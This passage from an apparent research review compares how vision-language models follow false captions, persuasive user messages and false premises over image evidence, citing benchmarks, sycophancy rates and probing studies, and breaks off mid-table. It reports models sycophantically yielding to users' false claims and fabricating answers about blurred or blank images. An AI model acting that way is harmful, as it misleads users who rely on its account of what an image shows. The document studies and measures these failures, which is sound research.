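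Three other tests used questions about all 250 charts. The first assumed that the chart contained something absent, such as a benchmark line. The second stated a wrong number, for example that a method made about 20 errors when the chart showed 14, and asked the model to build on it. The third asked for information that the chart could not provide. An answer scored 1 for rejecting the premise or admitting the limit, 0.5 for hedging and 0 for answering as asked.

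| Model | False caption | Absent element | Wrong number | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
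| Phi-4 Multimodal | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.56 |

On false captions, both flagships, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were clearly ahead of every open-weight model. This is the best evidence for a proprietary advantage, since the open-weight group includes some very large models. The advantage was narrower on the questions. Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, matched GPT-5.2 on wrong numbers and unanswerable questions. It averaged 0.78 over the three kinds of question, against 0.81 for GPT-5.2 and 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On false captions, Llama 4 Maverick's score was closer to the flagships' scores than to Qwen3-VL-235B's.

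GPT-4o wrote the tests and judged the answers, which might have favoured another OpenAI model. When Mistral Large wrote new tests for 50 of the charts, GPT-5.2's resistance to false captions stayed at 0.89.

Oamen and colleagues also scored the overall quality of each description out of 100, but this score doesn't show how often a model repeats false claims from the caption. GPT-5.2 scored 91.6 with the original captions and 91.3 with the altered ones. This small drop doesn't show that it is more robust than the open-weight models, because most of their scores rose and the rest barely fell. On the same 100 charts, all eight models scored higher with an altered caption than with no caption, including Phi-4 Multimodal, which repeated nearly every false claim that it mentioned. The true part of the caption helped the models cover more of the chart, which raised their scores more than a few false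 details lowered them.

Within Qwen3-VL, resistance to false captions rises with the number of active parameters, from 0.30 at 3 billion to 0.43 at 8 billion and 0.54 at 22 billion. The other three columns rise in the same order. The smallest and largest of these counts belong to mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, whose names give both total and active parameters. Ranked by total parameters, the scores are uneven, because the 30B model scores lower than the 8B model. Oamen and colleagues conclude from this uneven order that the number of active parameters does not explain resistance on its own. The scores are consistent with a rule based on active parameters, but three models are too few to establish one.

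A model that resists false text may still misreport what the image shows. When the researchers blurred a label beyond recovery and asked about it, GPT-5.2 invented an answer in 96% of cases and flagged a problem in only 8% (some responses did both). Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged a problem in 71% of cases and the open-weight models in 5 to 19%, so GPT-5.2 was much closer to the open-weight models than to the other flagship.

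### Small proprietary models under persuasion

ConText-VQA, the persuasion test from Zhang and colleagues, provides the strongest evidence against a general proprietary advantage. After one message, averaged over the four styles, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 84.6% of its correct answers and GPT-4o kept 69.9%, more than any of the seven open-weight models. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 27.4% and GPT-4o mini kept 16.3%, less than any of the seven, including InternVL3-1B, which kept 42.1%.

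The average was 49.6% for the four proprietary models and 53.1% for the seven open-weight ones, all 8B or smaller. These averages are a poor guide to any particular model, because the proprietary group contains both the best and the worst results. GPT-4o led InternVL3-8B by only 5 points, because plain repetition so often swayed GPT-4o's answers.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the messages, so its own score may be too high. But Gemini 2.5 Flash did badly, which suggests that models aren't generally better at resisting being misled by text written by a model from the same developer.

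GPT-4o mini's ranking depends heavily on the test. It kept more of its VQAv2 accuracy under false descriptions than any open-weight model in Deng and colleagues' study, but it was the weakest of all eleven models in ConText-VQA. The prompt in the first test warned the model that the text might be wrong. In the second, a user insisted on a particular answer, and GPT-4o mini gave way almost every time.

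### V-FAT: a gap in one kind of question

V-FAT has four proprietary and eight open-weight entries, and the two groups score about the same on most of the benchmark. The table shows averages of the accuracies that Wang and colleagues report.

| Questions | Proprietary | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, all levels | 72.3% | 72.8% |
| Open-ended, level 1 (atypical image, neutral question) | 67.2% | 67.5% |
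| Open-ended, level 2 (ordinary image, false premise) | 69.3% | 51.4% |
| Open-ended, level 3 (atypical image, false premise) | 59.1% | 57.9% |

The proprietary models' advantage comes almost entirely from open-ended questions at level 2. Even there, the open-weight InternVL3-78B scored 65.2%, higher than the proprietary Claude Haiku 4.5 and Seed 1.6. The Qwen models and GLM-4.6V, also open-weight, scored between 40% and 56%. Five of the eight open-weight entries are Qwen models, so the open-weight average mostly reflects one developer's approach to training.

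The strongest open-weight model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, averaged 82.8% on multiple-choice questions, behind only Gemini-3-Flash (88.7%) and ahead of GPT-5.1 (79.3%), Seed 1.6 (60.9%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (60.3%). On open-ended questions, it averaged 64.2%, behind GPT-5.1 (70.9%) and Gemini-3-Flash (76.4%). Wang and colleagues see this as a weakness of open-weight models in conversation. However, GPT-5.1's lead again comes only from level 2. Over levels 1 and 3, Qwen2.5-VL-72B averaged 68.4% and GPT-5.1 67.1%, a difference well within sampling error. Gemini-3-Flash was ahead at every level.

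Gemini-3-Flash had the best results in V-FAT even though it is not its maker's largest model, so cheaper models aren't always less resistant. Flagship models can also fail badly. GPT-5.1 did so when given Lai and Huang's most confident false descriptions, while the open-weight Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct mostly resisted them. GPT-5.1's failure depended heavily on which model had written the descriptions.

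### Is the gap between flagships and small models about size?

In ConText-VQA, GPT-4o kept 54 points more than GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 57 points more than Gemini 2.5 Flash. These gaps are larger than any between two sizes of an open-weight family in the same study. They are not clear evidence that size has a strong effect, because OpenAI and Google have not published the sizes of these models or enough about their training to rule out other causes. For example, a company may train its cheaper model on different data or reward it more for agreeable answers.

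The GPT-5 family has three tiers, so it can serve as a check. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, using 2,170 image-question pairs designed to provoke hallucinations, meaning claims that the image or known facts do not support. About 200 pairs test sycophancy. In one example, the user asks whether the cancer in a scan is very serious when the scan shows no cancer, and the sycophantic reply is yes.

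The sycophancy results are error rates, so a lower number is better. The main measure counts an answer as a hallucination if it matches a wrong answer the researchers listed in advance. Two other measures split the answer into separate claims and check each one, the first with fixed rules and a small language model, the second with a GPT model. All figures in the table are percentages, measured without the fuzzing that gives the study its name.

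| Model | All questions, main measure | Sycophancy, main measure | Sycophancy, claims checked by rules | Sycophancy, claims checked by GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 35.3 | 24.5 | 25.0 | 46.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 32.8 | 32.0 | 29.3 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5 | 26.0 | 29.0 | 27.3 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 25.8 | 17.0 | 11.5 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 18.3 | 36.5 |

The full GPT-5 made fewer errors overall than the mini and nano versions, but on the sycophancy questions it did slightly worse than nano on all three measures and slightly better than mini on only two. Its overall gain came partly from declining to answer impossible questions more often, such as one about the last digit of pi, and from inventing fewer references. Nano's apparent lead over mini on sycophancy may be due to chance, because each rate has a standard error of about 3 points. The main measure is also rough, as it matched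 human annotators' judgments on only 74% of answers.

Google's flagship also has no advantage on the main measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a sycophancy rate of 28.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 26.5%, although the two were 57 points apart in ConText-VQA. The sycophancy questions include a false assumption without pointing it out, while the ConText-VQA messages argue openly against a correct answer. The flagships are better at keeping a correct answer when challenged, but they do not seem better at noticing a false assumption.

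These questions have no version without the false assumption, so an error could come from misreading the image or from deferring to the prompt. A small model that defers less often but misreads more images could therefore score the same as a flagship model.

Zhou and colleagues also provide direct evidence that training can change sycophancy while size stays fixed. They tested the open-weight InternVL3.5 family at successive stages of training. The 8B model's sycophancy rate was 18.5% after pretraining, 26.5% after training to follow instructions, 28.0% after training on preferred answers and 36.5% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. For the 14B, 30B and 38B models, the rate was 7 to 15 percentage points higher after the final stage than after pretraining. Researchers can see such changes in open-weight models, but they see only the finished version of a proprietary model, so they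 cannot tell an effect of later training from an effect of size.

Oamen and colleagues likewise attribute reliance on captions to instruction training rather than to weak ability. Their main example is that Gemma-3-27B resisted false captions better than Phi-4 Multimodal despite describing charts less well, but their own scores show that Gemma described them better. Gemma and Qwen3-VL-30B make a better example, because Qwen described charts better than Gemma but followed false captions more often. However, the study did not test this explanation by changing a model's training.

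None of these comparisons of proprietary models separates the effect of model size from the effect of model family. Doing so would require several proprietary models with known sizes and the same training, or at least a developer willing to publish its models' sizes and training details.

### Generation and the vision encoder

Newer releases can differ from their predecessors more than flagships differ from small models, and they are not reliably better. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the sycophancy rate fell by 12 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 on the main measure, and by more on both claim-based measures, but GPT-5.2 scored worse than GPT-5.1 on all three. Among open-weight models, the rate rose from 11.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 25.5% for Qwen3-VL-8B, although the two were level when a GPT model checked their claims.

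Whether a model is proprietary or open-weight is a poor predictor of these rates. On the main measure, the proprietary models ranged from 17.0% to 34.0% and the open-weight ones from 11.5% to 51.5%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the lowest rate on that measure, but GPT-5.1 did better than it on both claim-based measures.

The study also measured resistance under "fuzzing", a software-testing technique that automatically alters inputs to provoke failures. For each of four models, a search procedure learned which alterations caused the most errors. The options included irrelevant text, appeals to experts and distracting additions to the image. GPT-5.2's sycophancy rate stayed at 21.5%, while Gemini-3-Flash's rose from 34% to 53% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 12% to 38%. Qwen3-VL-8B's rose from 25.5% to 36%, but the published results show the same row of fifteen numbers for that model and for Gemini-3-Flash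 in another test, so at least one row is wrong. GPT-5.2's errors about objects, however, rose from 23% to 59%. Since the alterations affected images as well as text, none of these increases measures textual bias alone.

A model's vision encoder might matter more than whether its weights are open. In *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined whether models whose encoders resemble human vision are harder to mislead. To measure this resemblance, they used image features from the encoders of 12 open-weight models, from 256 million to 10 billion parameters, to predict brain activity in eight people looking at photographs. They then made 6,400 false claims to each model, such as denying that a visible object was there, and asked it to agree or disagree. If the model disagreed, they applied more pressure.

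Models agreed less often if their encoders better predicted activity in the early visual cortex, which processes basic features such as edges. The correlation was −0.44, so encoder similarity would account for about a fifth of the variation in agreement. With only 12 models, this is weak evidence. A permutation test gave a p-value of 0.071, above the usual threshold of 0.05, although a bootstrap confidence interval narrowly excluded zero. The correlation was strongest for denials that an object existed (−0.60, p = 0.040), but this was the best result from 30 combinations of brain region and type of claim, and would not be significant after correcting for that many tests.

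Individual results also fit the theory poorly. Qwen2-VL-2B had the encoder most similar to early visual cortex but accepted 73% of the claims. SmolVLM-500M accepted 4% and SmolVLM-256M accepted 99%, although both use the same type of encoder. Agreement didn't rise or fall steadily with model size either, and the largest model, PaliGemma2-10B, had the highest rate.

The design may explain some of these extremes. Every claim was false, so a model that always answered "disagree" would look perfectly resistant, and one that always answered "agree" would appear to have no resistance, regardless of the images. Two models from Liquid AI, at 1.6B and 8B, have identical agreement rates to a tenth of a point, which would be odd if both were basing their answers on the images. Including true claims would have shown whether models were giving the same answer every time. Shah and colleagues needed access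 to each encoder, so they could not include proprietary models, and their results cannot show whether the encoder predicts resistance better than access type does.

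## Do models that follow the text fail to see the image?

Models that follow the text often see the image correctly. Li and colleagues found that models rejected a false description more than 80% of the time when asked about it on its own, but often followed the same description during a task. Poor perception also contributes, especially in small models and in scenes where the model has to work out who is doing what.

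### What each explanation predicts about size

A model that calls a purple carrot orange after reading a false description may have failed to recognise the colour, or it may have recognised it and followed the text anyway.

If a model follows the text because it perceives the image poorly, it should also get the colour wrong when the prompt contains no description. Enlarging the language model should then give only limited improvement, since most model families use nearly the same vision encoder at every size. A larger language model may still help somewhat by making better use of the encoder's output.

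If the model is deferring to the text, it should get the colour right without the description and wrong with it. An instruction to trust the image should then help, but it can do little for a model that never identified the colour. A larger model might weigh the image and the text better, or it might follow the prompt more faithfully, including its mistakes. Comparisons of model sizes on misleading text have found both patterns, though larger models resisted better in most families.

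### Asking about the false description on its own

Li and colleagues ran a verification test on 456 items from MM-SystemOneBias, each with a false description of the image. They asked the models only whether the description was true, so the right answer was always no. The decision models rejected 86.5% of the descriptions, and the general-purpose models rejected 83.4%.

The models also did the original task with the false description in the prompt, once without further guidance and once with an image-first instruction to treat the added information as unverified and base the answer on the images. The table shows the percentage error rates on this task.

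| Items | Decision models: default | Image-first | General-purpose models: default | Image-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26.4 | 20.0 | 42.2 | 34.3 |
| Description rejected in the verification test | 21.5 | 14.7 | 37.4 | 27.6 |
| Description accepted in the verification test | 55.0 | 52.4 | 66.2 | 68.3 |

Models were much more likely to get the task wrong when they had accepted the false description on its own, so perception matters. But they rejected so many descriptions that roughly 70% of the decision models' errors, and three-quarters of the general-purpose models', came on descriptions they had rejected. The instruction helped mainly on these rejected descriptions, as expected if models defer to the text. Its effect on them varied widely between models, cutting d3-mini's error rate from 29% to 10% but Clef-Flash's only from 14% to 13%.

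These figures somewhat overstate how much the models defer to the text. A model can reject a false claim about a web page and still choose the wrong button for an unrelated reason, and Li and colleagues do not give error rates for these 456 items without the description. The drop under the image-first instruction is a safer guide to how many errors the text caused. On descriptions the models rejected, it was 7 points for the decision models and 10 for the general-purpose ones. Models that tend to answer "no" also score better on the verification test.

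The results for Qwen3.5 help explain why its 9B model resisted misleading text better than its 4B model. In the verification test, the 4B model accepted 23.9% of the false descriptions and the 9B model accepted 15.2%. On the descriptions that each model had rejected, the task error rate fell from 50.5% to 37.4%. If only the acceptance rate had changed, the overall error rate would have fallen by about 1.5 points, but it fell by 14. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the 9B model deferring less to text it could recognize as false. However, a yes-or-no test doesn't measure confidence, and the 9B model may instead have identified the image content with more confidence when it rejected a description.

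### Describing the image before the text arrives

Lai and Huang separated the two explanations by controlling when a model receives the false text. GPT-5.1 scored only 7.9% on atypical images when it received the image and the strong false text together. In the staged version, the model first described the image without access to the text. A second call then received the question, the false text and the description, but not the image, and gave the final answer.

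GPT-5.1's accuracy rose to 84.2% when one call described the picture and a second answered from the description without seeing the picture. The description must usually have contained the evidence needed, so poor perception can't explain most of the collapse in accuracy. When the first call also received the false text, accuracy was 63.7%, so the text appears to have affected what the model reported seeing as well as how it chose between sources. Such errors may not divide cleanly into failures of perception and deference to the text.

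The staged version scored almost the same, 85.0%, on the 100 images for which GPT-4o wrote the false text, although that change of writer had sharply raised GPT-5.1's score with the ordinary prompt. It apparently read the images about equally well whichever model had written the text.

The other models gained less from withholding the text during the description. Four improved by 4 to 8 points, while Kimi-K2.5 did 5 points worse. Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct also did worse, dropping from 77.8% with everything in one prompt to 68.0% with the staged version.

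### Recognizing the objects but not who does what

*When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models by having them fill a gap in a sentence about a picture. In the paper's example, the picture shows women playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball, and the sentence is "Some women are playing __ on the beach." A model given only the sentence tends to choose "volleyball".

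The study, from September 2026, divides the task into four stages. The first three are yes-or-no questions about the image:

1. Is soccer being played in the image?
2. Are the women playing soccer, and are the men playing volleyball?
3. Are the women playing volleyball, and are the men playing soccer?

The fourth stage is the completion itself. Fang and colleagues compared two groups of cases where the model guessed the wrong word from the sentence alone. After receiving the image, the model kept the wrong word in "biased" cases and corrected it in "no-bias" cases. The table shows percentage accuracy at each stage.

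| Model | Biased: right object | Right relationship | Alternative rejected | No-bias: right object | Right relationship | Alternative rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 92.9 | 87.5 | 16.1 | 98.7 | 94.4 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.1 | 74.4 | 25.6 | 78.2 | 89.4 | 57.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | 86.4 | 88.6 | 25.0 | 93.9 | 95.8 | 52.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 83.8 | 83.8 | 29.7 | 95.4 | 97.5 | 61.1 |

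In the biased cases, the models usually recognized the right object but seldom rejected the misleading alternative. Fang and colleagues interpret this as a failure to exclude misleading visual cues. A tendency to say yes would produce the same pattern, because "yes" is correct at the first two stages and "no" at the third. Even in the no-bias cases, where the model filled the gap correctly, it rejected the alternative only 53 to 61% of the time, so the third stage is not a reliable test of what a model has understood.

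Rejection was much more common in MM-SystemOneBias. Fang and colleagues' biased cases include only sentences the model had already got wrong, which probably explains part of the difference. Their example picture also does show the misleading activity, but different people are doing it.

When a model passed all three visual stages, it usually filled the gap correctly, even when the sentence strongly suggested a wrong word. Fang and colleagues measured the strength of this suggestion by dividing the probability that the model gave its own wrong guess from the sentence alone by the sum of that probability and the probability of the right word. Accuracy was 90 to 96% when this value was at least 0.99 and 93 to 98% when it was lower.

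It was thus uncommon here for a model to see the image correctly and then follow the language, although the prompt contained no false statement and didn't press for a wrong answer. It did happen, and a small change in wording, such as from "holding up to her" to "holding in front of her", could reverse the model's choice of word. Fang and colleagues selected 100 such pairs per model to show that the effect exists, so the pairs don't show how common it is.

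Model size mattered mostly before the final stage. Gemma 3 12B passed all three visual stages in 935 cases, compared with 193 for Gemma 3 4B. In those cases, the 12B model was right 93% of the time and the 4B model 96%. The larger model's advantage in this task therefore appears to come from better perception, the opposite of what the verification test suggests for Qwen3.5.

### Keeping track of the source

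A model might also read both the image and the caption correctly but lose track of which one a fact came from. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2026) tested this on 11 open-weight models by pairing photographs with captions of unrelated scenes and asking what was in the image or what was in the caption. The score is the share of valid answers that came from the requested source minus the share that came from the other. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the request made no difference.

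Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored close to 1. Larger models generally did better, and many smaller ones often reported the wrong source. Confusion about sources could therefore explain some of the smaller models' errors with false captions, but it is unlikely to explain the errors of models like Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

Many models receive special markers around the image in their input. Hua and colleagues removed these markers from the input of three of the best models, or swapped them with the caption's label. The models could still report what was in the image, but their accuracy on the caption fell to about chance. Image vectors are so different from word vectors that a simple classifier separated the two perfectly before the language model had processed them. A caption has no such distinguishing feature and is easy to confuse with the rest of the prompt.

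The questions in this study always specified whether to use the image or the caption. A model that can report the image's contents on request may still use the caption when the question doesn't specify a source.

### Answering questions about a blank image

In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) asked nine open-weight models 1,000 questions about objects, counts, positions and everyday knowledge, once with the real photograph and once with a black image of the same size. They added no misleading text. They used three measures of how each model handled the black image.

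Latent anomaly detection (LAD) tests whether the model registers that something is missing. Hong and Quan took statements such as "The image is completely black" and measured how much more probable the black image made them. If $S(a)$ is the average log-probability per token of statement $a$, then

$$\text{LAD} = \max_a \left[ S_{\text{black}}(a) - S_{\text{real}}(a) \right]$$

A value above 1.5 counts as registering the change. At 1.5, the black image makes one of the statements about 4.5 times as probable per token.

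The visual necessity score (VNS) measures how much the model's output depends on the image. For each token, it compares the model's predictions given the real image with its predictions given the black one, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The score is the average divergence over the 30% of tokens where the predictions differ most, and the threshold is 1.0.

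The last measurement is whether the reply commits to an answer or refuses. A language model made this judgment, and it was right in about 95% of the 200 cases the researchers checked. Together, the measurements give four outcomes.

| Outcome | Registers the black image | Output depends on the image | Reply to the black image | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual blindness | No | Not considered | Either | 5.6% |
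| Language shortcut | Yes | No | Either | 18.6% |
| Visual sycophancy | Yes | Yes | Commits to an answer | 28.1% |
| Robust refusal | Yes | Yes | Refuses | 47.8% |

If a model is shown a black image, asked "What colour is the carrot?" and answers "orange", the outcome could be any of the first three. "Visual sycophancy" is a misleading name, since no user gives an opinion, and "fabricated answer" describes it better. Raising the VNS threshold from 0.5 to 2.0 lowers its share from 36% to 15%.

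The next table shows how the outcomes change with model size, in per cent. The last column includes every reply that gives a definite answer, regardless of outcome.

| Model | Language shortcut | Fabricated answer | Refusal | All committed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.5 | 25.5 | 46.9 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 4.7 | 40.1 | 55.2 | 40.4 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 21.2 | 34.3 | 44.5 | 45.8 |
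| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 34.7 | 48.0 | 16.9 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.4 | 3.9 | 92.7 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 98.0 | 1.1 |

Hong and Quan conclude that larger models of the same generation fabricate more. For Qwen2.5-VL, this depends on what counts as fabrication. With a black image, the 72B model committed to an answer slightly less often overall than the 7B model, but nearly all of its committed answers passed the VNS threshold, so they were classified as "fabricated answers" rather than "language shortcuts". With random noise, fabricated answers instead fell from 46.2% at 7B to 6.9% at 72B.

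For Llama-3.2-Vision, committed answers did become more common with size, rising from 46% to 76%. But Hong and Quan ran the 90B model and Qwen2.5-VL-72B at 4 bits and the smaller models at 16 bits, so quantization could explain some of the change in either family. Qwen3-VL refused in 93 to 98% of cases, and its advantage over Qwen2.5-VL was much larger than that of any size over another within a family. Hong and Quan suspect a change in later training but could not isolate it.

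The current figures replace a much stronger claim. Earlier versions of the study reported that models fabricated answers in 75.9% of all cases and never refused, and that fabrication in Qwen2.5-VL rose from 72.4% at 7B to 95.3% at 72B. They counted a reply as a fabrication whenever it was more probable under the model than a fixed refusal sentence. A model's own reply nearly always is more probable, even when it is a refusal, so the test labelled 4,299 refusals as fabrications. The authors withdrew the claims that fabrication dominates and that refusal had disappeared.

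The same error weakens the study's attempted fix. Hong and Quan took cases that the faulty test had labelled as fabrications and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer the replies it gave when shown real images over those it gave when shown black ones. After training, the model gave a definite answer on 99.7% of black images. About two-thirds of its supposed fabrications in the main test had been refusals, so the training probably taught it not to refuse.

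Tests with a black image are also weak evidence of whether models defer to false text. The questions assume that there is something to see, so they are closer to a false premise than to a false description. A missing picture is also much easier to notice than a carrot of the wrong colour.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

Researchers can look for visual evidence inside a model with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors. Hong and Quan found that probes could tell black images from real ones with at least 99% accuracy in all nine models. Yet the share of black images to which a model gave a committed answer ranged from 1.1% to 99.4%, so the information that the image was missing had little effect on some models' answers.

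In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) probed for the answer itself, using questions about the colour, material or shape of objects. If a model calls a red traffic light green, the probe tests whether the vectors for that part of the image favour "red" over other colours. These vectors come before the question in the input, so they can't contain anything from it. The probe found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of the errors by LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0% of those by Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

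A probe can find evidence that isn't there or miss evidence that is, so Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound. Let $m$ be the share of errors in which the probe finds no evidence, and $m_{\text{hidden}}$ the same share after blurring or partly covering the object. The true share $u$ of errors with unused evidence then satisfies

$$u \ge 1 - \frac{m}{m_{\text{hidden}}}$$

This assumes that the probe finds no evidence at least as often in images that truly lack it as in the altered ones. The bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. In another test, directing more of the model's attention to the object corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found evidence as when it had not, which suggests the models could have used some of that evidence. Because the questions contained no misleading text, the study can't show whether unused evidence explains why models follow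 such text. Both models are 7B, so it also can't show whether larger models use more of the evidence.

*Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) gives a reason for caution about such figures. Zhang examined wrong answers that three models of 7B to 8B gave to yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture. In 68 to 91% of the errors, the right answer was the top prediction in at least one of the model's middle layers. Zhang then replaced the internal state at those layers with the state from a question that had the opposite answer and that the model had answered correctly. If the middle layers drove the reply, this should have flipped it. The replacement flipped at most one of about 50 replies at any layer.

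Replacing individual attention heads, which move information between tokens, also had almost no effect, except in InternVL3-8B, where replacing one head flipped 26% of replies. That head did not appear to carry the answer, since neither "yes" nor "no" was among the words its output promoted most.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the "right answer" in the middle layers may be little more than a bias towards "yes". It appeared when the model had wrongly answered "no", but almost never when it had wrongly answered "yes". When Zhang added the middle-layer prediction back into the final output, it corrected 122 of 142 wrong "no" answers and none of 51 wrong "yes" answers. A general bias towards "yes" would produce the same pattern.

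Because the replacements failed, finding the right answer inside a model is weak evidence that the model saw the image correctly and then deferred to the text. The models may still use that information, since it could be spread over several layers or positions and Zhang changed only one place at a time. The verification test and the image-first instruction are better evidence of deference, because they compare the same model's answers with and without the false text or the warning.

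## Do models give text more weight than images, or is the text just clearer evidence?

Both happen, in different models. Some recent models give images more weight than text but still follow a false sentence, because the sentence states the answer outright while the model has to interpret the picture. Others, including the older LLaVA models, don't favour images, and some lean towards text even when both are about equally clear.

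### Blind faith and the training-data explanation

Deng and colleagues coined the phrase "blind faith in text" for models' tendency to follow relevant text even when it is wrong. On VQAv2, Claude Haiku's text preference ratio was 87% with accurate descriptions and 83% with false ones, so whether the text was true made little difference.

They suggest that the cause is an imbalance in training, which uses far more pure text than image-text data, and they offer a theorem in support. Let $N$ be the number of pure-text training examples and $M$ the number of image-text examples. For each kind of data, the theorem gives an upper limit on the model's expected loss, which is its average error on new examples. Both limits include a share of the same quantity $E$, the "cross-modal error". This is the largest gap between the two losses that any allowed setting of the model's parameters could produce.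 The shares are

$$\text{pure text: } \frac{M}{N+M}\,E \qquad\qquad \text{image and text: } \frac{N}{N+M}\,E$$

The rest of each limit is the lowest error that the model's design allows on that kind of data, plus a term that shrinks as the total training data grows. With nine pure-text examples for every image-text example, the limit includes a tenth of $E$ for pure text and nine-tenths for image-text data. Deng and colleagues infer that models may handle images with text less well than text alone, and may favour text as a result.

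The theorem doesn't establish that last step. Two upper limits can differ even when the actual losses are equal, and a high loss on image-text inputs could come from errors in either direction. The theorem also doesn't cover cases where an image and a text disagree. It assumes that training minimises the average loss over one pooled set of examples, but developers often train a language model first and add images later, as the Qwen team did for Qwen3-VL.

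A proper test of whether the training mixture causes the bias would compare models trained from the start on different mixtures of data. Deng and colleagues came closest with a small fine-tuning experiment on LLaVA-NeXT-7B. Leaving text-only data out of the mixture could make the model reject text indiscriminately. The mixture therefore seems to matter in fine-tuning, but the experiment can't show that it caused the original bias.

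Their study also contains evidence for a different explanation, that models may follow the text partly because they are more certain of it. They estimated how certain a model was of its answer from the image alone and from the text alone, using the average probability it assigned to the words of each answer. Models tended to follow the text when they were certain of the text's answer and uncertain of the image's, and to follow the image in the opposite case. When they were uncertain of both, they often gave a third answer.

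### Splitting a preference into evidence, weight and prior

Research on human perception offers a way to tell these explanations apart. When a person's senses disagree, the less reliable one usually has less influence, so blurring what people see makes them rely more on touch. Josh Barua, Kyle Mahowald and William Rudman apply this idea to images and text in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (October 2026).

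Suppose the text $t$ supports one answer, $a_T$, and the image $v$ supports another, $a_V$. The model's preference between them, given both sources and the question, is the log-odds

$$s_J = \log\frac{P(a_T \mid t, v)}{P(a_V \mid t, v)}$$

A positive value means the model assigns a higher probability to the text's answer, a negative value means it assigns a higher probability to the image's, and zero means it assigns both the same probability.

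By Bayes' rule, the odds after receiving evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much more probable that evidence would be under one answer than under the other. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

$$s_J = \log\frac{P(t, v \mid a_T)}{P(t, v \mid a_V)} + \pi_0$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the prior, the model's preference when it has only the question.

The next step assumes that the model treats the text and the image as independent evidence about the answer. The first term then splits into text evidence $e_T$ and image evidence $e_V$:

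$$s_J = e_T + e_V + \pi_0$$

We can measure these two quantities by giving the model one source at a time. Its preference with the text alone is $e_T + \pi_0$, so subtracting the prior $\pi_0$ leaves $e_T$. The same subtraction with the image alone gives $e_V$, which is normally negative because the image supports the other answer.

A model might give a source more or less influence in combination than it has alone. Barua and colleagues allow for this with a text weight $\beta_T$ and an image weight $\beta_V$:

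$$s_J = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

In the purple carrot example, suppose the false description provides evidence of +4 for "orange" and the photograph provides −2. Let the text weight be 0.6, the image weight 1.0 and, for simplicity, the prior 0. The total is

$$0.6 \times 4 + 1.0 \times (-2) + 0 = +0.4$$

The model gives the image more weight than the text but still assigns "orange" a probability of about 60%. A realistic prior for carrots would raise that probability.

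### Testing the formula on damaged images and text

To test this formula, Barua and colleagues used 2,765 conflicts between an image and a short passage. Most of the passages came from Deng and colleagues' false descriptions for VQAv2 and DocVQA, and the rest accompany real-world scenes from the RealworldQA benchmark. Barua and colleagues blurred each image at five strengths and replaced between 20% and 100% of the words in each passage, which gave 36 combinations per conflict, including the clean versions.

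They fitted the two weights using only cases in which at most one source was damaged, then used the formula to predict each model's preference on new questions with both sources damaged. For four open-weight models, the formula accounted for 69% to 86% of the variation in preference (R²).

A simpler rule that used only the source the model was more confident in lowered R² by 0.22 to 0.35, so the models seem to blend text and image rather than pick one. Fixing both weights at 1 lowered R² by 0.14 to 0.32. Letting the strength of one source change the influence of the other raised R² by at most 0.001, which supports the independence assumption.

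Barua and colleagues also tested the weights on other kinds of damage. They blacked out parts of the images and rewrote the passages to be progressively vaguer. One passage went from describing a brand name "clearly visible" on a pair of skis to describing partial lettering that looks like the start of the name. Weights fitted on the earlier tests predicted preferences in these cases about as well as newly fitted weights.

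The table gives the ratio of text weight to image weight, which is below 1 when the image has more weight. It also gives the ratio of average text evidence to average image evidence when neither source is damaged. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B come from repeating the experiment on larger models.

| Model | Weight ratio: DocVQA | VQAv2 | RealworldQA | Evidence ratio: DocVQA | VQAv2 | RealworldQA |
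|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
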